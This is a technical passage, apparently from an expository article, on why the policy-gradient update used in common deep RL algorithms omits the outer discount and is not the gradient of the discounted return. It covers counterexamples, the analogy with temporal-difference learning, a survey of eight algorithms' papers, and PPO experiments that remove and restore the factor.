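Both exact gradients point in the opposite direction to the update. The gradient of the undiscounted return is $198p(1-p)$, so the update omits a sum of $200p(1-p)$, which is a hundred times the size of the update and opposite in sign. This sum is the gain from reaching the state with reward 100 more often and the state with reward $-100$ less often. At $\gamma = 0$, the exact discounted gradient gives the second choice zero weight, whereas the mismatched update gives it full weight but counts only its immediate reward.

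Two features of the example look contrived. Nobody trains with $\gamma = 0$, and already at $\gamma = 0.02$ the critic sees enough of the final payment to turn this update around. But Nota and Thomas add that long tasks produce the same effect at 0.99 or higher. One can build such a task by adding steps on which both actions do the same thing. Suppose the second choice comes 100 steps after the first, and the final payment 600 steps after the second. At $\gamma = 0.99$, and leaving out the common factor $p(1-p)$, the slopes are

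$$\text{mismatched update:}\quad 2 - 4 + 200 \times 0.99^{600} \approx -1.52,$$

$$\text{discounted return:}\quad 2 + 0.99^{100}\,(-4 + 200 \times 0.99^{600}) \approx 0.71,$$

and 198 for the undiscounted return. Training again ends at the worst policy for both.

The other odd feature is that both states share a single parameter. With a separate parameter for each state, the original $\gamma = 0$ version of training would learn $a_1$ at the first choice and $a_2$ at the second. That earns $1 + 2 - 100 = -97$, which is a terrible undiscounted return but the best possible discounted one. Wang and colleagues report that the mismatched update converges globally when every state has its own parameters. Sharing a parameter lets learning at the second choice make the first choice worse. Nota and Thomas respond to the objection that this is artificial by noting that sharing occurs whenever the policy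 is a function approximator such as a neural network, or when the agent can't tell some states apart. That is right, although a large network can usually learn to treat two states differently if training favors it. Their example proves that such a reversal is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens in large networks.

Another of their examples shows ordinary short-sightedness, which is a different problem. Each state has its own parameter, and the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 some steps later. With a low discount factor $\gamma$, the mismatched update leads the agent to take the 1, but so does the exact gradient of the discounted return. The choice of $\gamma$ can explain that outcome, but not the result in the shared-parameter task, where the discounted return itself favours $a_1$.

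### Two separate defects

The field $-2p(1-p)$ has only one parameter, so it must be the gradient of some function. One such function is $-2p$, and adding a constant gives $1-2p$, the expected total of the first two payments. Training in this task therefore maximizes a well-defined objective, but the policy that maximizes it is the worst one for both returns.

The two-state task is the opposite case, since its update is not the gradient of any function but training still reaches the best policy. Lacking an objective and leading to a bad policy are therefore separate defects, and an update can have either one or both. For an example of both, suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode chooses between the two-state task and the other task, and the tasks have separate parameters. The combined update is not the gradient of any function, and it still leads to the worst policy in the other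 task. The cross-derivative test only compares the components of an update with each other and doesn't use either return, so neither passing nor failing it shows whether training will end in a good policy.

An update that fails the test lacks the convergence guarantee of a true gradient and can, in principle, move the parameters around a loop forever. Nota and Thomas consider such a cycle a problem too, though preferable to settling on the worst policy.

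The mismatched update can also be the gradient of an objective that lies between the usual ones. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives an example in a task that never ends. The task has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent starts in state 0. The action it picks, 0 or 1, becomes the next state. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0, while action 1 gives $-3/4$ in state 0 and $1/4$ in state 1. The policy picks action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both states, and $\gamma = 1/2$. At $p = 1/2$, the mismatched update, averaged over the long-run distribution of states, is zero, while the slope of the discounted return (scaled by $1-\gamma$) is $-1/16$.

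The formulas for all $p$ explain the gap. The scaled discounted return is $\tfrac12 p^2 - \tfrac34 p$ and the average reward per step is $p^2 - \tfrac34 p$. The mismatched update is the gradient of their midpoint, $\tfrac34 p^2 - \tfrac34 p$. This function has its minimum at $p = 1/2$, so training moves away from that point in either direction. From a start at $p = 0.6$, the mismatched update leads to $p = 1$, where the average reward is $1/4$ and the scaled discounted return is $-1/4$. The exact discounted gradient would lead to $p = 0$, where both are zero. The mismatched update therefore gives a good result only if the programmer wanted to maximize average reward.

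The paper includes this example because it also shows that the mismatch can remain even when the starting state quickly stops affecting the distribution of states, which might be expected to remove the mismatch by making early and late visits look alike. In this task, the starting state has no effect on the distribution after a single step.

### What the theorem covers

Nota and Thomas are explicit about the limits in the revised paper, which also corrects their survey of how well-known papers describe the update. The theorem concerns the average update, summed over whole episodes that come from the current policy, with exact action values. Several common additions fall outside it:

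- natural gradients
- replay buffers, which mix in steps from older policies
- entropy terms, which reward the policy for staying random

Such additions change the field, and each resulting method needs its own analysis. They might remove the asymmetry or make it worse.

Assuming exact values favours the mismatched update, and replacing them with a learned critic's estimates would not supply the missing objective. A learned critic is always somewhat out of date, and its errors depend on the history of training, so the average step isn't even a fixed function of $\theta$.

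Statements that $F$ is not a gradient "in general" also need qualifying, because $F$ is a gradient in every one-parameter task and in every episodic task where actions don't affect later states. Outside these cases nothing makes the cross-derivatives equal, so one should expect them to differ when a network has many parameters and its actions have lasting effects. The difference can be small. In the two-state task the cross-derivatives differ by a factor of $\gamma$, which is hardly noticeable at $\gamma = 0.999$. The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is in a given application, and Nota and Thomas call it an open question why methods that omit the outer discount have worked so well in practice.

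### Temporal-difference learning as a precedent

Reinforcement learning already had a widely used method whose average update is not a gradient. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, is the usual way to train a critic. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s),$$

where $w$ are the critic's parameters, and then changes $w$ by $\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla V_w(s)$. True gradient descent on $\delta^2/2$ would also take into account that $V_w(s')$ depends on $w$. TD treats that estimate as fixed. Richard Sutton coined the term "semi-gradient" for updates of this kind, which keep one part of a gradient and drop another, and Nota and Thomas at first used the same word for the mismatched policy update.

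TD fails the same symmetry test. In a system that cycles through three states in the order A, B, C, with a separate value estimate for each, TD moves the estimate for A toward a target that contains the estimate for B. Raising the estimate for B therefore increases the update of A. But the estimate for A doesn't affect the update of B, because A does not directly follow B, so one cross-derivative is positive and the other is zero. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) makes the general point that differentiating a gradient has to give a symmetric matrix, which TD typically doesn't.

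TD still converges in some settings. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) studied linear critics, whose estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. They proved that TD converges with probability 1 if the features are not redundant, the step sizes shrink suitably and the data come from one endless run of the policy under evaluation. Their proof doesn't need a height function. At every $w$, the average step has a positive inner product with the direction toward one particular solution $w^*$, so on average training closes in on it.

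They also showed that, in the simplest version of TD, the error at that solution is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of the best estimate that the features allow. This bound is loose at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the factor is 100, but if the features can represent the true values exactly, TD finds them. Bhandari and colleagues later bounded the speed of convergence by following the standard analysis of gradient descent nearly step by step. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) reinterprets TD so that the convergence proofs for gradient descent apply almost word for word.

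An update can benefit from not being a gradient. Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, studied why TD is often much faster than true gradient descent on the same error. Near a solution, the average update multiplies the distance vector by a matrix, and a gradient method is slow when one eigenvalue of this matrix is tiny, because the error in that direction hardly shrinks. An antisymmetric part rotates the error out of the slow direction and into faster ones. For example, the symmetric matrix with 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Replacing the zeros with 0.3 and $-0.3$ changes the eigenvalues to about 0.90 and 0.11, so the slowest part of the error shrinks roughly eleven times faster.

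Tsitsiklis and Van Roy described two ways TD can diverge when the conditions of its guarantees are not met: the states are drawn from a distribution other than the policy's own, or the critic is nonlinear. The first can happen with a single parameter. Let the estimates for two states be $w$ and $2w$, let the first state lead to the second, and let all rewards be zero, so that the right answer is $w = 0$. If the program updates only on that one transition, then $\delta = (2\gamma - 1)w$, and $w$ grows without limit for any $\gamma$ above one half. This update is still a gradient, because it has only one parameter. To address such failures, Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009), in *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, designed two true gradient versions of TD that converge even on data from another policy. One of them, GTD2, learned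 more slowly than ordinary TD on problems where ordinary TD converges.

Nota and Thomas point out that this precedent offers only limited reassurance about the mismatched update. TD is safe with a linear critic and data from its own policy, a guarantee that rests on a proof about the direction of its average step. The mismatched update can reach the worst policy even on data from its own policy, as the shared-parameter task shows, and at a fixed $\gamma$ no such proof can cover all tasks.

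Nota later proved a guarantee for the case where $\gamma$ rises toward 1 during training. The missing sum shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, so a programmer can make it shrink at least as fast as the learning rate, for example by setting the learning rate to $1/i$ and the discount factor to $1 - 1/i$ at update $i$. If episodes have bounded length and the policy is smooth enough, the gradient of the undiscounted return then goes to zero, as it would under true gradient ascent. Nota concedes that standard neural networks rarely meet the smoothness condition. The proof also uses the exact average update, and estimates of it become noisier as $\gamma$ approaches 1, since discounting was meant to reduce that noise.

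## Eight standard algorithms and what their papers said

The mismatched update became standard in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies and critics. To find out how researchers describe it, Nota and Thomas surveyed the papers behind eight popular algorithms. To avoid bias in choosing papers, they included every policy gradient algorithm in Stable-Baselines, a public code library that began as a copy of OpenAI's Baselines. The eight are A3C (counted together with its synchronous version, A2C), ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC. All the papers except PPO's appeared at leading machine learning conferences, and A3C's had about 2,900 citations by February 2020.

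For each algorithm, Nota and Thomas read the pseudocode, the paper's background and theory sections, and several public implementations. These included the original developers' code for the five algorithms that had it, and versions from Stable-Baselines and other libraries such as TF-Agents, Garage and Spinning Up. They checked whether the actor's update omits the outer discount, whether the paper acknowledges the omission, and whether it makes false or misleading claims about the objective.

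All eight algorithms omit the outer discount, and only one paper points this out. Nota and Thomas don't name it, but it is most likely *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which states in an appendix that "we typically do not discount the state distribution, only the rewards." On the third question, the survey found fault with six of the eight papers. Two make false claims about a gradient, the SAC paper overstates what Thomas had shown, and three are misleading. Nota and Thomas left out their analyses of DDPG and TRPO for lack of space, so readers cannot check those two verdicts.

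### Two false gradient claims

A3C runs many copies of an agent in parallel and pools their updates. Let $R_t$ be the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward, discounted from that step. According to the background section of *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016), the product $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,R_t$ estimates the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_t]$ without bias. That is true if $a_t$ is the only decision that affects $R_t$. In a longer episode, later decisions also affect $R_t$, and earlier ones determine which state the agent is in at step $t$.

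The two-state task from the proof makes the gap visible. The agent earns 1 if it picks $a_1$ twice, with probabilities $p = \sigma(\theta_1)$ and $q = \sigma(\theta_2)$. With $\sigma'_1$ and $\sigma'_2$ for the slopes of the logistic function at the two parameters, the components are:

| Step | Gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R_t]$ | Average of the A3C paper's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $t=0$ | $(\gamma q\,\sigma'_1,\; \gamma p\,\sigma'_2)$ | $(\gamma q\,\sigma'_1,\; 0)$ |
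| $t=1$ | $(q\,\sigma'_1,\; p\,\sigma'_2)$ | $(0,\; p\,\sigma'_2)$ |

The estimate at step 0 omits the second decision, and the estimate at step 1 omits the first. The right-hand column sums to $(\gamma q\,\sigma'_1,\; p\,\sigma'_2)$, which is the mismatched update $F$.

ACKTR is a version of A3C that follows an approximate natural gradient. In *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation*, Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017) give the discounted return as the goal and then write its gradient as

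$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \Psi^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\Psi^t$ is "often chosen to be the advantage function." (The $t$ is an index, not a power.) They go on to define that advantage with a discount. The right-hand side is then $F$, and the equation is false in general for $\gamma$ below 1. Putting $\gamma^t$ into $\Psi^t$ would repair it.

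Both errors are in background sections and don't affect the experiments. ACKTR needed a third to a half as much experience as A2C on average, regardless of what its update maximizes.

### What the SAC paper got right and wrong

SAC rewards the policy for entropy as well as for doing the task. Entropy measures how random the policy is, and is highest when all actions are equally likely. Haarnoja and colleagues go further than the other teams by concluding that methods that don't discount the states typically don't optimize the discounted objective. They write that these methods "optimize average reward, with the discount serving to reduce variance," and cite Thomas. But Thomas showed this only under a condition that usually fails when actions affect later states.

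The appendix also gives a formula for the objective that, according to Haarnoja and colleagues, these methods do optimize. Leaving out the entropy, their description of it amounts to adding up the discounted value of every state the policy visits. Collecting the terms that contain each reward gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \mathbb{E}\big[V_\gamma(s_t)\big] = \sum_{l \ge 0} \frac{1-\gamma^{\,l+1}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}[r_l].$$

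The weights in this sum grow with time because a late reward counts towards the value of every state before it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first reward has weight 1, the hundredth about 63, and very late ones nearly 100. In a task that never ends, the weights level off, so comparing policies by this sum per step amounts to comparing their average rewards, which fits the average-reward claim.

The mismatched update isn't the gradient of this objective either, because it leaves out the gain from visiting valuable states more often. In the two-state task the formula gives $(1+\gamma)pq$, whose cross-derivatives agree, while those of $F$ do not. The follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), repeats the passage word for word.

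### Misleading without being false

ACER extends A3C by reusing old experience. In *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016) state that the goal is to maximize the discounted return. They then introduce $F$ as "the discounted approximation to the policy gradient" and say that several other quantities can replace the advantage in it "without introducing bias." These replacements add no bias relative to $F$, because they leave the average update unchanged, but $F$ is itself a biased estimate of the discounted gradient. Nota and Thomas argue that a reader will probably take the passage to mean that $F$ is unbiased for some objective.

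The ACER paper's use of the word "approximation" is partly justified. Nota later used it too, calling an update that puts discounted action values into the undiscounted gradient a "discounted approximation," and added that people have often mistaken this update for the gradient of the discounted objective. The ACER paper doesn't specify which gradient $F$ approximates.

TD3 trains a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action $\pi_\phi(s)$ in a given state. Its critic is differentiable, so the program can compute how the estimated value would change if the action changed slightly, and adjust the policy accordingly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, write the gradient of the discounted return as

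$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\pi}\Big[\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi(s)}\,\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\Big]$$

and never define $p_\pi$. If it is the discounted state distribution, as in the earlier DDPG paper, the equation is correct up to scale. But Fujimoto and colleagues also use $p_\pi$ for the states that make up an episode when they define the return, and those states are not draws from the discounted distribution. If $p_\pi$ is instead the ordinary distribution of visited states, the definition of the return makes sense and the gradient equation is wrong in general. The program uses neither distribution, since it averages over states from a buffer of old experience.

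### What the 2026 revision withdrew

The 2020 version of *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* claimed more than the current one. It said that the direction most methods approximate is not the gradient of any function, and it listed A3C, ACKTR and SAC as papers with erroneous claims. In the October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas count two erroneous gradient claims and one overstatement. They now call SAC's claim an overstatement because their theorem is about episodes that end, while the SAC passage is about tasks that never end. The theorem therefore cannot refute the passage, but the passage still claims more than Thomas had proved.

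The revision also stops treating the eight complete updates as instances of $F$. All eight lack the outer discount, but each differs from $F$ in other ways:

| Algorithm | States in the actor's update | Other differences from $F$ | Verdict on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C / A2C | current policy's | entropy bonus | false gradient claim |
| ACKTR | current policy's | approximate natural gradient | false gradient claim |
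| SAC | replay buffer | entropy counted as reward | overstated citation |
| ACER | current policy's and replayed | capped weights, limit on policy change | misleading |
| TD3 | replay buffer | deterministic policy | misleading |
| PPO | current policy's, several passes per batch | clipped surrogate | not misleading |
| TRPO | current policy's | surrogate with a limit on policy change | analysis not printed |
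| DDPG | replay buffer | deterministic policy | analysis not printed |

### PPO and the objective of a single batch

PPO passed the survey because its paper makes a narrower claim. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and optimizing a surrogate, a function of that batch whose gradient is the usual update. Nota and Thomas comment that this avoids the question of whether the updates from successive batches are all gradients of one function.

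In the two-state task they aren't. Suppose the program has collected a very large batch with probabilities $p_0$ and $q_0$. PPO's surrogate multiplies the advantage of each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Averaged per episode, and before any clipping, it is

$$L(p,q) = \gamma q_0\,(p-p_0) + p_0\,(q-q_0).$$

For a given batch, this is a linear function of $p$ and $q$, and its gradient at the old parameters is exactly $F$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p_0 = q_0 = 0.5$, its slope is 0.45 in $p$ and 0.50 in $q$. If $p_0$ rises to 0.6, the slope in $q$ for the next batch rises by 0.10. If $q_0$ rises to 0.6 instead, the slope in $p$ rises by 0.09. These two changes would be equal if $F$ were the gradient of a single function, so no such function exists, even though each batch has its own objective.

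The surrogate can be trusted only near the policy that collected the data. The plane above rises all the way to $p = q = 1$, so a program that maximized it would jump to a deterministic policy after one batch. PPO prevents this by clipping. With $\rho_t$ for the probability ratio and $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage, it maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

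where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, the surrogate stops rising at $p = 0.6$. There the ratio is 1.2 for $a_1$, which has a positive advantage, and 0.8 for $a_2$, which has a negative one. Taking the minimum ensures that clipping removes only the incentive to move further. A change that makes matters worse still counts in full.

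Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping it averaged $-0.39$, because its score on one task was far below the random policy's. The best version that penalized policy change instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

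PPO's first step on each batch uses the surrogate's gradient at the old parameters, which estimates the mismatched update. Later steps start from changed parameters, where some terms are already clipped, so the total parameter change isn't a multiple of $F$. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to determine whether PPO's complete update is the gradient of any objective.

PPO's averaging over the steps in a batch also affects the test, because it divides $F$ by the mean episode length, which is $1+p$ in the two-state task. The averaged update fails the test even at $\gamma = 1$, because its cross-derivatives, $\sigma'_1\sigma'_2/(1+p)$ and $\sigma'_1\sigma'_2/(1+p)^2$, differ. The failure is harmless because the averaged update is a positive multiple of a true gradient and still climbs the undiscounted return.

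### Natural gradients and entropy bonuses

ACKTR's natural gradient needs the same adjusted test as the older natural actor-critics, but ACKTR only approximates the Fisher information matrix. For each layer, Wu and colleagues build the approximation from two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the derivatives of its outputs. An update takes only 10 to 25 percent more computation than an ordinary one.

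The entropy bonus in A3C does not rescue $F$ in the two-state task. A3C adds $\beta\,\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta(s_t))$ at each visited state, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy there and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. This term includes the effect of the parameters on randomness in the present state but not on which states come next. It therefore treats entropy as a reward with a discount factor of 0. The difference between the cross-derivatives of the combined update is

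$$\sigma'_1\,\sigma'_2\,\big[(1-\gamma) - \beta\,\theta_2\big].$$

This is zero only on the line $\theta_2 = (1-\gamma)/\beta$, where the two omissions cancel. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$, that line is $\theta_2 = 1$, or $q \approx 0.73$. The combined update is therefore not the gradient of any function on any region.

SAC handles entropy more consistently. Its critic adds the entropy of future states to the estimated value, so an action gets credit for leading to states where the policy can stay random.

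### Replayed data and the wrong states

DDPG, TD3 and SAC train on random samples from a replay buffer, which makes much better use of each step but includes data from older versions of the policy. TD3 and SAC can avoid using the old actions in the actor's update by using the critic to evaluate the action the current policy would take, but they still use the old states.

Algorithms that need the recorded actions can correct for them by importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one. Correcting for the states as well would require multiplying these ratios over a whole run of steps, and the product can become enormous. According to Wang and colleagues in the ACER paper, Degris and colleagues (2012) instead used a single ratio per step and left the states weighted by how often the old policy visited them. ACER uses this approach,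 but caps the ratio to reduce noise and adds a correction that makes the capped estimate unbiased, though here too only relative to an approximation, because the states keep their old weights.

*Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) explains the problem in general terms. An unbiased estimate of the discounted gradient requires states sampled from the current policy's discounted distribution. Sampling them is impractical, so programmers use the states they have.

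Imani and colleagues published a counterexample to this practice in 2018. A small task shows how such a failure can arise even without discounting. The agent first goes to room B with probability $p$ and to room C otherwise. The rooms look identical, so it must choose "left" with the same probability $x$ in both. In B, the reward is 2 for left and 0 for right. In C, the reward is 0 for left and 1 for right. The best policy always goes to B and chooses left, for a reward of 2.

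Suppose the data come from an old policy that went to C in 80 percent of episodes. With exact action values and corrected action probabilities, the update for $x$ is proportional to

$$0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.4.$$

It is negative whatever the current policy does, so $x$ falls towards 0. Once $x$ is below one third, room C is worth more than room B, and training lowers $p$ as well. The agent ends up going to C and choosing right, for a reward of 1, even if it starts at $p = x = 0.99$, where the policy earns about 1.96. The true gradient would use the current policy's own visits, so its slope for $x$ would be proportional to $3p - 1$. From the same start, it would lead to the best policy.

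The update in this task also fails the cross-derivative test, because the update for $p$ depends on $x$ but the update for $x$ does not depend on $p$. The task has no discounting, so restoring the outer discount factor would not help. The missing discount factor is therefore only one of two errors in how replay-based algorithms weight states.

The example is harsher than ordinary replay because its data always come from the same old policy, while a real buffer gradually fills with the current policy's experience. If the agent keeps going to B, B's share of the buffer rises, and the update for $x$ turns positive once that share exceeds one third. The risk is greatest with a large buffer and a policy that changes quickly, or with a fixed dataset.

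### The same update in later work

Later descriptions of these algorithms keep the same form. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as an outer loop that collects data and estimates advantages, and an inner loop that optimizes a surrogate on them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the loss for TD3's actor as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))\big],$$

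where $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data. There is no discount weight on the states. The loss has a gradient as long as the critic and the data stay fixed, just as PPO's surrogate does on one batch.

In *The role of the discount factor gamma in policy gradient algorithms*, a post on the forum for RLlib, another widely used library, a user makes the opposite mistake to the one in the ACKTR paper. The user notes that the code follows the undiscounted form of the policy gradient theorem and uses $\gamma$ only to calculate the advantage, and infers that the algorithm maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards even when $\gamma$ is below 1. That would be right if actions never affected later states, but in the two-state task the update $F$ is the gradient of neither the undiscounted return nor the discounted one.

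## PPO on simulated robots with the factor left out and put back

All eight surveyed algorithms omit the outer discount. Between 2020 and 2023, three groups tested the effect of this omission by putting the factor back and training again. The uncorrected update often did as well as the corrected one or better, but each group also found tasks where it did worse.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gave the actor and the critic separate discount factors, $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_C$. The actor's update at step $t$ has weight $\gamma_A^t$, and the critic estimates returns discounted by $\gamma_C$. The usual code sets $\gamma_A = 1$ and $\gamma_C$ below 1. If the goal is to maximize the undiscounted return, both should be 1, so the critic's factor is wrong. If the goal is to maximize the discounted return, both should equal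 the $\gamma$ in the objective, so the actor's factor is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two cases separately, using PPO on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most of the simulated robots, which include HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, learn to run. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the robot can observe how much time has passed. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each curve averages 30 runs, and the learning rates were tuned for each curve so that no version did worse because it used a rate suited to another. Zhang and colleagues did not use generalized advantage estimation, a common technique with a setting that acts much like a second discount factor.

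### When the goal is the undiscounted return

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PPO on six tasks with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best value was always below 1. Setting the discount to 1 usually lowered the undiscounted return, although theory prescribes 1 for maximizing that return.

The obvious explanation is noise in the critic's training targets. This version of PPO trains its critic on the rewards that actually followed each step, and a long sum of rewards varies a lot between episodes. If every reward had independent noise of the same size, an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps would have 1,000 times the variance of a single reward, compared with about 50 times for a discounted sum at $\gamma_C = 0.99$.

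To test whether noise was the whole explanation, Zhang and colleagues changed how the critic learns. PPO-TD trains it by temporal-difference learning, which uses only one step of experience and then the critic's own estimate. This leaves much less noise for the discount to suppress. At $\gamma_C = 1$, PPO-TD beat ordinary PPO in four tasks, which fits the noise explanation. But PPO-TD still did better with $\gamma_C$ below 1.

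PPO-TD-Ex reduces the remaining noise. It resets the simulator to the same state several times, samples another action each time and averages the resulting targets. It also computes the actor's advantages without a discount, so $\gamma_C$ affects only the critic's training. The extra steps don't count towards the training budget, and they should help if the critic is accurate. At $\gamma_C = 0.99$ they did almost no harm. At $\gamma_C = 1$, adding any of them significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks. The extra targets rely on the critic's estimates for states it never trained on, so Zhang and colleagues infer that an undiscounted critic generalizes worse.

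PPO-FHTD drops the discount altogether. Its critic predicts the undiscounted sum of the next $H$ rewards, and learns each prediction from the prediction that is one step shorter at the next state. Changing $H$ changes how far ahead the critic looks, without a discount factor that scales down the noise. Zhang and colleagues compared two designs:

- The network learns only the horizons from 1 to $H$, with a separate output for each on top of shared hidden layers. The best $H$ was usually below 1,024, even though 1,024 steps cover a whole episode and leave no bias.
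- The network always learns all 1,024 horizons, and the actor uses the output for horizon $H$. Here $H = 1{,}024$ was almost always among the best choices.

A shorter horizon therefore helped mainly when it meant that the hidden layers did not have to learn long-range predictions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the critic's discount sets a trade-off between bias, variance and representation (the features that the hidden layers compute).

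The comparison doesn't fully separate noise from representation, because noisy long-range targets always train the shared layers in the second design. But a noise-free calculation supports their view. In a process with 100 states, random rewards and 30 random features per state, they made some states look nearly alike and computed how closely the best linear critic could match the true values. The relative error, averaged over 10,000 random draws, grew with $\gamma$. They don't claim that this happens in every task.

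Omitting the outer discount is therefore correct for this goal, and the bias comes from the critic. Nota and Thomas analysed the same bias, so the update may still not be the gradient of any objective. In these six tasks, using a critic that was easier to learn helped more than the bias hurt.

### When the goal is the discounted return

In theory, the update for a discounted objective should include the outer discount. Zhang and colleagues put it back into PPO and called the result DisPPO. They compared it with ordinary PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, using six discount factors for each, which made 12 tasks. They scored both methods by discounted return, the objective DisPPO is designed to optimize, but ordinary PPO still did better on 8 of the 12 tasks.

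One reason could be that PPO learns from every step at full weight, which avoids the waste of late data that Thomas described. Zhang and colleagues proposed that the late steps help mainly by training the hidden layers, since a running robot meets similar situations early and late.

They tested this with a third version, AuxPPO. Its network has two output layers on the same hidden layers. One output layer, with parameters $\theta$ (including the hidden layers), controls the robot. The other, with parameters $\theta'$, never acts and only provides extra training. If $L_t$ is PPO's clipped surrogate for step $t$, the three versions maximize

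$$\text{PPO:}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t L_t(\theta) + (1-\gamma^t)\,L_t(\theta),$$

$$\text{DisPPO:}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t L_t(\theta),$$

$$\text{AuxPPO:}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t L_t(\theta) + (1-\gamma^t)\,L_t(\theta').$$

In PPO the two weights add up to 1, which is the missing outer discount. In AuxPPO the part that theory rules out can improve the hidden layers but cannot directly change how the acting output layer uses them. (The extra term has an objective of its own at each update, but this objective changes along with the policy, so the decomposition doesn't conflict with the theorem of Nota and Thomas.)

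AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all eight tasks that PPO had won, and by the end of training it roughly matched PPO in five of them. The gain was unclear for Ant at discounts of 0.9, 0.93 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the acting output layer learned too slowly there, because its own updates still shrink with $\gamma^t$. The evidence for better representations is therefore good in five tasks but weak in the three Ant tasks, where PPO may have benefited from training the acting layer on more data.

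If late steps help because they resemble early ones, they should do harm when they reward the opposite behaviour. Zhang and colleagues built such tasks by reversing the sign of the reward once $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.05. The reversal comes after step 299 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and after step 29 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The steps after it hardly affect the discounted return, but they make up 70 percent of a full episode in the first case and 97 percent in the second. PPO did much worse than both DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks, while AuxPPO did about as well as DisPPO.

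The robot could observe the time, so in principle one network could have learned to reverse its behaviour at the right moment. PPO's worse results are therefore an example of the interference in Nota and Thomas's shared-parameter task, where learning at a later choice made the first choice worse, but here it occurred in a neural network at ordinary discount factors. However, the reversal is artificial, and Zhang and colleagues timed it so that most of the data would mislead an uncorrected learner.

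### Averaging the discount over visits to a state

DisPPO gives a late step almost no weight even if the robot is in a state that also occurs early. Che, Vasan and Mahmood, in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, keep the discounted objective but share the weight among all visits to a state. If $s$ occurs several times in the data, each visit gets the average

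$$c(s) = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_t = s]}{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t = s]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s_t = s]$ is 1 if step $t$ is in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that occurs at steps 0 and 300 would have weights of 1 and 0.05 under the usual correction. With averaging, both visits get about 0.52. The total weight of the state is unchanged, so over enough data the average update still follows the discounted gradient. Up to a constant, $c(s)$ is the ratio of the discounted state distribution to the undiscounted one.

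Counting visits is impossible when states are camera images or joint angles that never repeat exactly, so Che and colleagues train a small network to predict $\gamma^t$ from the state by least squares. The best prediction for a state is the average of $\gamma^t$ over visits to it, and similar states get similar predictions. The program then multiplies each step's contribution to the actor's update by the prediction.

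Averaging also makes the weights less noisy because it removes variation between visits to the same state. Che and colleagues checked this on a 9-by-9 grid, where they could calculate the exact discounted distribution. On finite batches of data, their weights were closer to that distribution than the plain $\gamma^t$ weights and varied less from batch to batch. Averaging therefore recovers useful information from late data, as Thomas had hoped off-policy methods might.

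The advantage disappears when time is part of the state, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Each state then occurs at only one time, so the best prediction of $\gamma^t$ is $\gamma^t$ itself.

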